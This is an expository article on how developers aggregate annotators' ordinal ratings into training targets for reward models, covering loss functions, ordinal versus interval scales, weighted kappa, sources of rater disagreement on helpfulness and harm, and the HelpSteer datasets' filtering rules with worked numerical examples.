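# Aggregating annotator ratings on ordinal scales when training reward models

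## Ordered ratings and the reward models trained on them

A reward model scores a language model's responses, after training on human or AI judgements of other responses. Developers use those scores to train a second model, the policy, to write responses that earn a high reward. The judgements are often ratings on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness or 0 to 4 for harm. Several raters may score the same response, and they often disagree. Aggregation combines their ratings into the single target per response that the usual training methods need. That target may be the mean rating, the median, or the share of raters who chose each category. The ratings reach the policy only through the reward model, so the policy cannot learn from anything that aggregation discards.

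### From a score to a policy

Reward models are usually trained for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In classical reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, whose fixed rules return a reward. Conversation has no such rules, so the reward model takes the place of the environment, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. In the most common design, engineers add one linear layer to a language model to convert its internal state at the end of the response into a single number.

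Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the number that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from a dataset and responses that the policy generates. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a restraint like this, a policy can learn to produce odd text that scores well but reads badly, because the reward only approximates what people want.

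Rejection sampling and best-of-N sampling are simpler ways to use a reward model. In rejection sampling, the developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and fine-tunes the policy on the responses kept. Best-of-N sampling skips the fine-tuning and returns the top response to the user. Both methods select a response using only the order of the rewards within a prompt, whereas the objective $J$ averages the sizes of the rewards, so it also depends on how far apart the reward model scores good and bad responses.

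### Two training targets

Reward models learn mostly from one of two kinds of label: a rating of one response, or a comparison of two.

For ratings, let $s$ be the number that stands for all the raters' scores of response $y$. The squared-error loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SE}}(\theta) = \left(r_\theta(x,y) - s\right)^2,$$

which training averages over the dataset and drives down. If the target is 3 and the model outputs 2.2, the loss is 0.64, and a miss twice as large costs four times as much. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained models of this type to predict helpfulness between 0 and 4. Rewards from such a model are in the units of the rating scale, and they inherit whatever those units mean. Where the scale measures harm, the developer has to flip the sign, so that more harm means less reward.

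For comparisons, the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Replacing each strength by $e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any real number, which suits the output of a neural network. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the probability becomes

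$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\right).$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69. If the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31; if it is lower by 1, the loss is 1.31. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and a Bradley-Terry reward of 2 has no meaning by itself. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons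 without a separate reward model, also assumes Bradley-Terry.

Rating each response separately takes one judgement per response, whereas the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. Sixteen responses to one prompt need 16 ratings, but comparing every pair takes 120 judgements. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) chose separate ratings for *HelpSteer* partly for this reason.

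Ratings and comparisons also record different things. In the 2024 study, annotators both rated and compared the same pairs of responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A comparison can pick up differences that fall within one category of a coarse five-point scale. Researchers can derive comparisons from ratings by pairing a high-rated response with a lower-rated one, but in early experiments Wang and colleagues found that labels made this way trained Bradley-Terry models comparatively poorly.

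The two training targets produced similarly accurate reward models on the matched data. On RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses first, a squared-error model trained on helpfulness scored 93.0 and a plain Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5. Starting the Bradley-Terry training from the finished squared-error model raised its score to 92.7. These gaps are small and come from one base model and one benchmark, so they hardly settle which target is better.

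### Categories with an order but no known distances

Squared error treats ratings as quantities, so the gap between 1 and 2 counts as much as the gap between 3 and 4. But the levels on a rating scale may not be evenly spaced. Below are the five levels of a helpfulness scale from NVIDIA's 2023 HelpSteer dataset and of a harm scale that Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave to people judging responses to adversarial prompts.

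| Level | Helpfulness, numbered 0 to 4 | Harm, numbered 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0: no use at all; misses what the user wanted | 1: no harm or negative impact |
| Second | 1: mostly misses the request, but of some small use | 2: minor, negligible impact |
| Third | 2: partly helpful, but misses the overall goal in some way | 3: noticeable harm, manageable with some effort |
| Fourth | 3: mostly helpful, with room for improvement | 4: significant harm with lasting consequences |
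| Highest | 4: extremely helpful, fully in the spirit of the request | 5: severe harm, possibly irreversible |

Both scales are ordinal, meaning that their categories have a known order but unknown spacing. On the harm scale, the first step goes from no harm to negligible harm, and the last goes from lasting damage to damage that may be permanent. Few people would call those steps equal, and the wording doesn't specify their ratio. The numbers only show the order of the categories. One scale starts at 0 and the other at 1, and a designer could relabel the harm levels 0, 1, 3, 10 and 50 without changing what any rater meant.

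An interval scale has equal distances between adjacent values as well as an order. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the rise from 20 to 30. The distinction comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who also matched each type of scale with suitable statistics. The table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists the median and percentiles for ordinal data, and the arithmetic mean only for interval data and above. This is because the relabelling above leaves the median rating of an odd-sized panel in the same category, but can substantially change where the mean falls relative to the categories.

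Statisticians have never fully accepted this as a rule about which calculations to allow. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that users of the typology ignore both the classical criticisms of it and decades of later work in data analysis. An average of ordinal ratings may still be useful, but it assumes a spacing between rating levels that the raters did not supply. How much harm this assumption does has to be checked empirically for each dataset.

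### Where ordered ratings are in use

Human preference data for language models now comes mainly as comparisons. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the common practice as of 2026 is to train on rankings, often keeping 1-to-5 ratings as metadata. The comparisons are often ordinal too, since annotators commonly use a graded scale to say how much better one response is. Most developers then discard the grades and keep only which response won, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) reports scales of 3 to 19 points in a group of well-known papers on training AI with human feedback.

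AI judges, language models that read a response and grade it, have become a large new source of ratings for single responses. Under a prompt in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), the judge briefly justifies its assessment and then gives a score from 1 to 10. The judge for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano reasons about two candidate responses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). In training, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) runs the same kind of judge on every pair of responses that the policy generates for a prompt.

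A judge can rank responses well but give scores that are less useful. *RRC* (2026) reports an experiment with two reward models trained from the same small Llama model on the same preference data. One output only a number, and the other generated its verdict as text. The second ranked responses clearly better, but most of its advantage disappeared when its scores were used as rewards in reinforcement learning.

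Ordered feedback can also be inferred from conversations, without asking users for ratings. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort users' replies in real conversations by satisfaction. Discarding the unclear replies left about 186,000 examples at four levels, numbered 1 to 4: explicit rejection, error correction, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The order is clear enough, but it would be hard to justify any particular distance between correcting a mistake and asking an interested follow-up question.

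These methods cover only part of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage. A verifiable reward might come from a program that checks an answer, in which case there are no ratings to aggregate. A rubric is a written list of grading criteria that someone or something still has to apply. RLHF is still used alongside these rewards. In the *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) recipe, it follows two stages of training on other rewards and is used to improve instruction-following and the overall quality of interaction.

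### Four responses and ten raters

In an invented example for comparing aggregation rules, ten raters score four responses on a harm scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe). Each row of the table is a histogram showing how many raters chose each category.

| Response | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

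The raters are unanimous about A and D. B's ratings are polarised, meaning they cluster at two separated parts of the scale. Most of the panel rated C harmless, but two people rated it severe. Some disagreement about harm is normal. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected 20 to 30 ratings on a five-point harm scale for each of 1,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated image. They measured an overall inter-rater reliability of only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

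Five summaries of such a row recur in what follows. Response C shows how each one works.

| Summary | Definition | Response C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | the sum of the ratings divided by the number of raters | 11/10 = 1.1 |
| Median | the middle rating in sorted order; with an even number of raters, halfway between the middle two | 0 |
| Mode | the category that the most raters chose; there may be a tie | 0 |
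| Rating distribution | the share of raters who chose each category | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.2 |
| Cumulative distribution | for each category, the share who chose it or a lower one | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 |

If $p_k$ is the share of raters who chose category $k$, the mean is $\sum_k k\,p_k$ and the cumulative distribution is $F_k = \sum_{j \le k} p_j$. Subtracting neighbouring values of $F$ gives back the shares, so the last two rows of the table contain the same information. The mean, median and mode each reduce this information to one number, and many different histograms share the same value.

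Coarse categories lose information in a similar way, before anyone aggregates the ratings. Kagrecha and colleagues imagine two public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each get 60% approval in a yes-or-no poll. A finer scale could show that opinions cluster at the extremes on abortion and near the middle on traffic.

They formally define the cumulative distribution as the limit that the share of ratings at or below each category approaches as the number of raters grows without bound. Ten raters give only an estimate of it. A category that 5% of the population would choose has about a 60% chance of not appearing among ten raters drawn at random, which matters if that category is "severe". For now, we treat the ten raters as the whole panel and their ratings as exact. A reward model that outputs a single number has to place A, B, C and D on one scale, with less reward for more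 harm, so we have to decide which of the four it should penalise most.

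## Why raters give the same response different ratings

Of the ten raters in the invented example, six gave response C a 0, two gave it a 4, and the other two gave it a 1 and a 2. There are at least three possible explanations for the 4s. The two raters may have made an error, such as misreading the response or clicking the wrong button. They may differ from the others in scale use, meaning how a rater habitually turns judgements into categories, and give a 4 to anything that troubles them at all. Or they may really judge C to be severely harmful, because they noticed a risk that the others missed or because they hold different values.

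The right training target depends on the explanation. If the 4s are errors, the developer should pool the ratings with a robust rule, which limits the effect of a few stray ratings. If the 4s come from raters using the scale differently, the developer should adjust the ratings to a common scale before combining them. If they are real judgements, there is nothing to correct, and any single number hides that two of the ten raters consider the response severe. The histogram is identical in all three cases, so the developer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as repeated ratings, the same person's ratings of other responses, or written explanations.

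### Weighted kappa

Studies of ordered ratings often summarise disagreement with quadratic-weighted kappa. It compares two raters, so with a larger panel researchers compute it for each pair of raters and then summarise the results, as *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) describes. The formula is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

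Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first rater put in category $i$ and the second in category $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share we would expect if the two rated independently but each still used every category as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and negative values mean less than chance. Because the weights use the squared distance between categories, a disagreement of four categories counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

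Suppose that one rater gives four responses the ratings 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table compares three possible second raters.

| Second rater's ratings | Observed mean squared gap | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 (identical) | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 2, 3 (reverses the first two) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (always one category higher) | 1 | 3.5 | 0.71 |

The rater in the last row ranks the responses in the same order as the first rater, but has a lower kappa with the first rater than the rater who ranks them differently. A low kappa therefore shows that raters gave different ratings, but not why.

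Quadratic weighted kappa also treats the categories as evenly spaced, because it squares the gap between their numbers. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) mentions this objection but sets it aside. When most ratings fall in one category, chance agreement is very high, so kappa can be low even if raters mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), ratings of the form of legal summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet the weighted kappa was -0.11. A harm dataset in which nearly every response is harmless could have the same problem.

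### Ratings that a rater would not repeat

The most direct way to measure error is to ask the same person twice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a study in which annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. After a long delay, they rated some pairs again with the order of the responses reversed. Their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, depending on the question, and never by more than one point. But two different annotators were more than one point apart in roughly 16% to 22% of comparisons, so momentary error can't explain most of the large disagreements in this task.

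Other tasks produce much less stable ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in two datasets where one person rated the same or very similar content more than once. In PRISM, a collection of conversations rated on a 100-point scale, scores for near-duplicates differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of cases. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

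The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was from 0 to 100. Some prompts were rewordings of the same request, and 16.7% of the paired ratings for these differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a 100 to one request for help in defeating a reactor's safety systems and a 0 to another.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 of the PRISM inconsistencies, all on identical content, by likely cause. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers people give when they have no opinion. Another 32% were preferences that the annotator seemed to construct on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can look balanced one day and evasive the next. Such ratings carry some information about the response, so they aren't purely error.

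More raters help if their errors are independent and average out to zero. The standard error of a mean of $n$ ratings is then $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one rating, so five raters cut it by 55% compared with one. But the errors in PluriHarms may not average out. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this gap could be a ceiling effect, since an annotator who rates most harmful prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

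Repeated ratings can miss differences in how annotators interpret the instructions. One annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency check, and the remedy is to clarify the instruction rather than change how the ratings are averaged. Asking annotators to explain their ratings can expose such cases. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the VariErr dataset, which used two rounds to separate mistakes from legitimate variation. Four annotators first labelled 500 items about logical inference and explained each label. They then judged whether each label-explanation pair was valid.

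### How raters use a harm scale

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, model the step from a perception of harm to a category. Let $V_i$ be the true severity of item $i$, which nobody can observe directly. Rater $j$ perceives a severity of

$$V_i^j = f_j(V_i),$$

where $f_j$ is that rater's own perception function. The rater then gives a score $S_{ij}$ between 0 and $K$, with probabilities that depend on the perceived severity:

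$$M_{jk}(V_i^j) = P(S_{ij} \ge k \mid V_i^j), \qquad P(S_{ij} = k \mid V_i^j) = M_{jk}(V_i^j) - M_{j(k+1)}(V_i^j).$$

Suppose a rater's chances of scoring an item at least 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting neighbouring values gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the scores 0 to 4, with an average of 1.9. A more lenient rater might perceive the same severity but have corresponding chances of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, for an average of 0.8.

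In this model, $f_j$ captures real differences of judgement, while $M_{jk}$ captures scale use and random error. The ratings show only their combined effect, so a rater who perceives more harm and a rater who tends to choose high numbers can give exactly the same scores.

Mishra and colleagues therefore measure something narrower, which they call responsiveness to severity. They compare a rater's scores with a binary reference $U$, where $U=1$ means unsafe. A responsive rater has two properties:

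- **Stochastic ordering.** A higher score should mean that an item is at least as likely to be unsafe: $P(U=1 \mid S=s_1) \ge P(U=1 \mid S=s_2)$ whenever $s_1 > s_2$.
- **Discrimination.** Unsafe items should be at least as likely as safe ones to reach any given score: $P(S \ge s \mid U=1) \ge P(S \ge s \mid U=0)$.

The metric for ordering is monotonic precision area (MPA). Write $\mathrm{Prec}(s)$ for the share of items with score $s$ that are unsafe. For each score, the metric adds up how far $\mathrm{Prec}(s)$ exceeds the highest precision reached so far at each step below it:

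$$Y(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left[\mathrm{Prec}(s) - \max_{0 \le j \le i} \mathrm{Prec}(j)\right].$$

The MPA is the area under this curve divided by the largest possible area, which is 6 for a scale from 0 to 4. If the precisions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the values of $Y$ are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 1.0 and 1.8. They sum to 3, so the MPA is 0.5. The rater loses credit because a score of 2 indicates no more danger than a score of 1.

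Weighted recall area (WRA) is the metric for discrimination:

$$\mathrm{WRA} = \sum_{s=0}^{K} P(S < s \mid U=0)\,P(S = s \mid U=1).$$

A rater's WRA is the probability that the rater gives a randomly chosen unsafe item a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A rater who gives every item a 2 has a WRA of zero.

In simulations, the two metrics detected different rating habits. When raters lowered some of their scores, the WRA fell but the MPA barely changed, because the order of the scores stayed mostly the same. When raters gave most items a 0 and assigned the higher scores at random among the severe ones, the MPA dropped sharply but the WRA did not.

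Mishra and colleagues applied the metrics to two public datasets, grouping raters by three traits at once, such as ethnicity, age and gender. The first was the image data from Rastogi and colleagues, which pairs the crowd's harm ratings, here numbered 0 to 4, with safe-or-unsafe verdicts from five experts who followed written guidelines. The second, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, contains 107,620 online comments with toxicity ratings from 0 to 4.

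Measured against the experts' verdicts on the images, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to that of other groups. They separated safe from unsafe images about as well as others did, but a higher score from them was a weaker sign of greater severity under the guidelines. For East Asian raters as a whole, the share of unsafe images did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3, so the experts' verdicts don't support an aggregation rule that treats the difference between those scores as two full points of harm.

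When the other crowd raters supplied the reference, the ranking changed, and groups of Black raters had the lowest values on both metrics. The ratings were the same in both analyses, so scale use alone can't account for the change. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd as a whole misses harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, whereas the experts' guidelines may cover them.

The type of harm mattered more than the raters' ethnicity. The table gives the MPA for each ethnic group against the experts' verdicts.

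| Group | Sexual content | Violence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Within each column, the groups differ by at most 0.11, but every group scores much lower on bias than on sexual content. A developer can infer less about the experts' likely verdict from a rating of 3 for bias than from a 3 for sexual content, whoever gave the rating.

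In the toxicity data, which had only the crowd-based reference, LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important had lower MPA. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two metrics combined. These results compare raters with a majority view, and Mishra and colleagues warn against using them to exclude anyone. They recommend inspecting the items behind a low value, checking the instructions and encouraging raters to use the full scale. Statistical models can also estimate and remove each rater's severity, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes for judges of language models.

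### When raters prefer opposite responses

Comparing two ratings by the same person removes much of the effect of scale use. A harsh rater may give two responses 1 and 2 where a lenient one gives 3 and 4, but both prefer the second response. As long as raters never give a lower category to the response they think is better, scale use can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it. If two raters have opposite preferences, the cause must therefore be error or a real difference of judgement.

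Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined such reversals in two datasets of human judgements, using the individual annotations rather than the combined labels:

- **MultiPref** has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair, chose a response or declared a tie, and said whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. The pool had 189 annotators.
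- **HelpSteer2** has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators, from a pool of roughly 1,000, rated the helpfulness of each response separately on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or none. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one significantly preferred the other. Quadratic-weighted kappa was low, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, so anyone who uses only that release will see less disagreement.

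From each dataset, the researchers read 100 pairs on which annotators had diverged, and they developed ten categories for the causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then tested the categories by labelling 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate (an unweighted kappa of just under 0.6).

| Class | Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
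| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. When a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which they preferred. Another cause is an underspecified prompt, which can be sensibly read in two ways. When a user asked a model to pretend to be a database server, one response described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command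 prompt.

The "errors" in the last row are faults in the responses. This row mixes annotator error with judgement, because some annotators may overlook a fault, such as a false statement, while others may notice it but consider it minor.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotation mistakes. The evidence is good but indirect, because they inferred the causes from the text of the responses without asking the annotators. They also labelled only diverging pairs, so the frequencies don't show how often responses differ in length when everyone agrees on the winner. Still, the result makes it hard to justify treating the minority's vote as noise, as happens when standard reward models are trained on majority labels.

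### Disagreement about safety

Ratings of harm show at least as much disagreement. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with AI systems. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.24 for the DICES data it used and 0.27 for Kumar's toxicity ratings, where 1 is perfect. Professional training doesn't necessarily help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists could not reach a reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, which the study attributes to their different clinical frameworks.

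Disagreement also varies with how harmful the content is. In PluriHarms, people agreed most about clearly benign prompts, and Li and colleagues found the widest spread of ratings at middle to fairly high levels of harm. A safety threshold is also most likely to fall among these borderline items.

Some of the differences are associated with raters' demographics. In the image data, Rastogi and colleagues found that when raters scored harm to themselves, a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference, and a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57. When the same people used the same scale to predict how harmful others would find the image, these probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53. A general habit of choosing high numbers should have affected both questions about equally, so at least part of the gap between groups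 seems to reflect a difference in judgement.

Demographics are a poor predictor of how an individual will rate, though. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompt explained 27%. A 2025 competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues also points to individual differences. Teams predicted how particular annotators would rate items, including sarcasm from 1 to 6 and the similarity of two questions from -5 to 5. Examples of an annotator's earlier ratings greatly improved the best overall system's predictions, and demographics barely helped, although a team with a smaller model benefited from knowing nationality and ethnicity.

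A person's history helps predict their ratings, which it could not do if the ratings differed only through random error, so some of the differences between raters must be stable. Raters may differ in how they use the scale as well as in how they judge the response. One team noticed that a particular annotator favoured positive labels. But such habits seem unlikely to explain the items on which annotators disagree most. For example, when four annotators rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?", they answered -3, -1, 4 and 5.

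When each item has few raters, these stable differences make the label depend on who is on the panel. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by drawing five ratings for each image from one demographic group and five from everyone else, then averaging each set and applying a threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and counted the images on which the two panels disagreed at least half the time. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images as unsafe that panels of the remaining raters labelled safe.

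## Turning three to five ratings into a label

Few developers can afford ten raters per response. When Kagrecha and colleagues looked for data to test aggregation methods, they found that popular RLHF datasets had fewer than six raters per item. With so few ratings, one person can change the label substantially. Developers who want a label that careful annotators would agree on can discard the ratings that look out of place and trust the rest. If they want to capture the spread of opinion in a population, they can treat the raters as a small sample and estimate what a larger group would have said. These two goals are very different when a response divides people.

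### How the HelpSteer datasets choose three ratings

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are a well-documented example of discarding. The first one had a single annotator per response. For its successor, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, required at least three ratings per response. Each annotator rated both responses to a prompt in turn, which made it easier to keep the two scores consistent with each other. The helpfulness ratings, from 0 to 4, then went through five steps:

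1. Three annotators rate the response.
2. If their ratings differ by more than 2 points, two more annotators rate it.
3. The developers keep the three ratings that agree most.
4. If those three still differ by more than 2 points, for either response to a prompt, the developers drop the prompt and both responses.
5. They average the three ratings and round the result to a whole number.

The average sample had 3.41 annotators, which implies that about one in five needed the two extra annotators. Step 4 removed about 10% of the samples. The company that supplied the annotators also ran its own checks and removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. Altogether, about half of all annotations did not reach the final dataset of 21,362 rated responses.

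For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators also rated which of the two responses was better, on a scale from -3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues left out 0 so that annotators had to prefer one response. They again kept the three closest annotations, dropped the task if those three spanned more than 2 points, and otherwise averaged and rounded them. In one of their examples, the annotations are -3, -1, 2 and 3. The closest three are -1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the task is dropped.

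Rounding brings back the ties that the scale was designed to prevent. If the annotations are -1, -1 and 1, their average is -0.33, which rounds to 0. Two of the three annotators slightly preferred the first response, but the label records no preference. Wang and colleagues excluded every task whose average rounded to 0, which made up 22% of those left after the spread filter. The two filters together removed about 30% of the tasks, leaving 7,118.

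Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied nearly the same procedure to a larger collection that includes science, programming and 13 languages other than English. They removed a whole sample if even one annotator judged that neither response was valid, whereas the earlier project had ignored only that annotation. They published the samples with a label of 0 but did not train reward models on them.

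### One rating can reverse the label

Suppose the first three raters give a response 0, 3 and 4 for helpfulness. Because the highest and lowest ratings are 4 points apart, two more raters score it, and they give it 0 and 4. The closest three ratings are 3, 4 and 4, which average 3.67, so the response receives the top label of 4, although two of the five raters found it useless.

The table compares this case with two others.

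| Ratings | Mean | Median | Three closest | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 0, 4 | 2.2 | 3 | 3, 4, 4 | 4 |
| 0, 3, 4, 0, 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The second row differs from the first only in the last rating, which is 1 instead of 4. The mean falls by 0.6 and the median by 2, but the label falls from the top of the scale to the bottom. The procedure handles cases like the third row well. If the 4 is a mistake, discarding it gives the right label, whereas taking the mean would leave part of the error in the label.

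The extra raters also affect whether a contested response stays in the dataset. Any five ratings between 0 and 4 include three within 2 points of each other. If the median is 2 or less, the three lowest ratings are between 0 and 2; otherwise, the three highest are 3 or 4. So if the developers choose the closest three separately for each response, a response with five ratings can never fail step 4. The same is true of the preference scale, because annotators have to choose a side, so at least three of any five choose the same one, and ratings on the same side are at most 2 points apart. The spread filter therefore removes only tasks with fewer than five usable annotations, such as the one with -3, -1, 2 and 3.

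Response B from the invented example has polarised ratings, with half of its raters choosing 0 and half choosing 4. Any five of them include at least three who gave the same rating, so B would pass the filter. Its label would be 0 or 4, depending on which group happened to have more raters on the panel.

### Why agreement rises after filtering

Quadratic-weighted kappa rose sharply as the developers processed the data.

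| Dataset | Stage | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | Initial collection | 0.465 |
| | After clearer guidelines, quality checks and keeping the closest three | 0.706 |
| | After dropping samples with a spread above 2 | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Raw annotations | 0.489 |
| | After keeping the closest three and dropping tasks with a spread above 2 | 0.843 |
| | After excluding labels of 0 | 0.878 |

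The final agreement figure for HelpSteer3-Preference is 0.890. Wang and colleagues take the rise in agreement for the 2024 preference data as a sign that removing outliers effectively improves agreement. It does, but only because the method selects ratings that agree, and it would work just as well on meaningless ratings.

If three raters ignore the responses and pick numbers from 0 to 4 at random, their kappa is 0. Dropping every item on which their ratings differ by more than 2 points leaves 52% of the items. On these, the mean squared gap between two raters is 1.54, compared with 3.08 expected by chance, so kappa rises to 0.50. Keeping only the closest three of five ratings can raise kappa even more. If five raters each toss a coin to choose between 0 and 4, at least three always match, so the closest three ratings are identical and kappa is 1.

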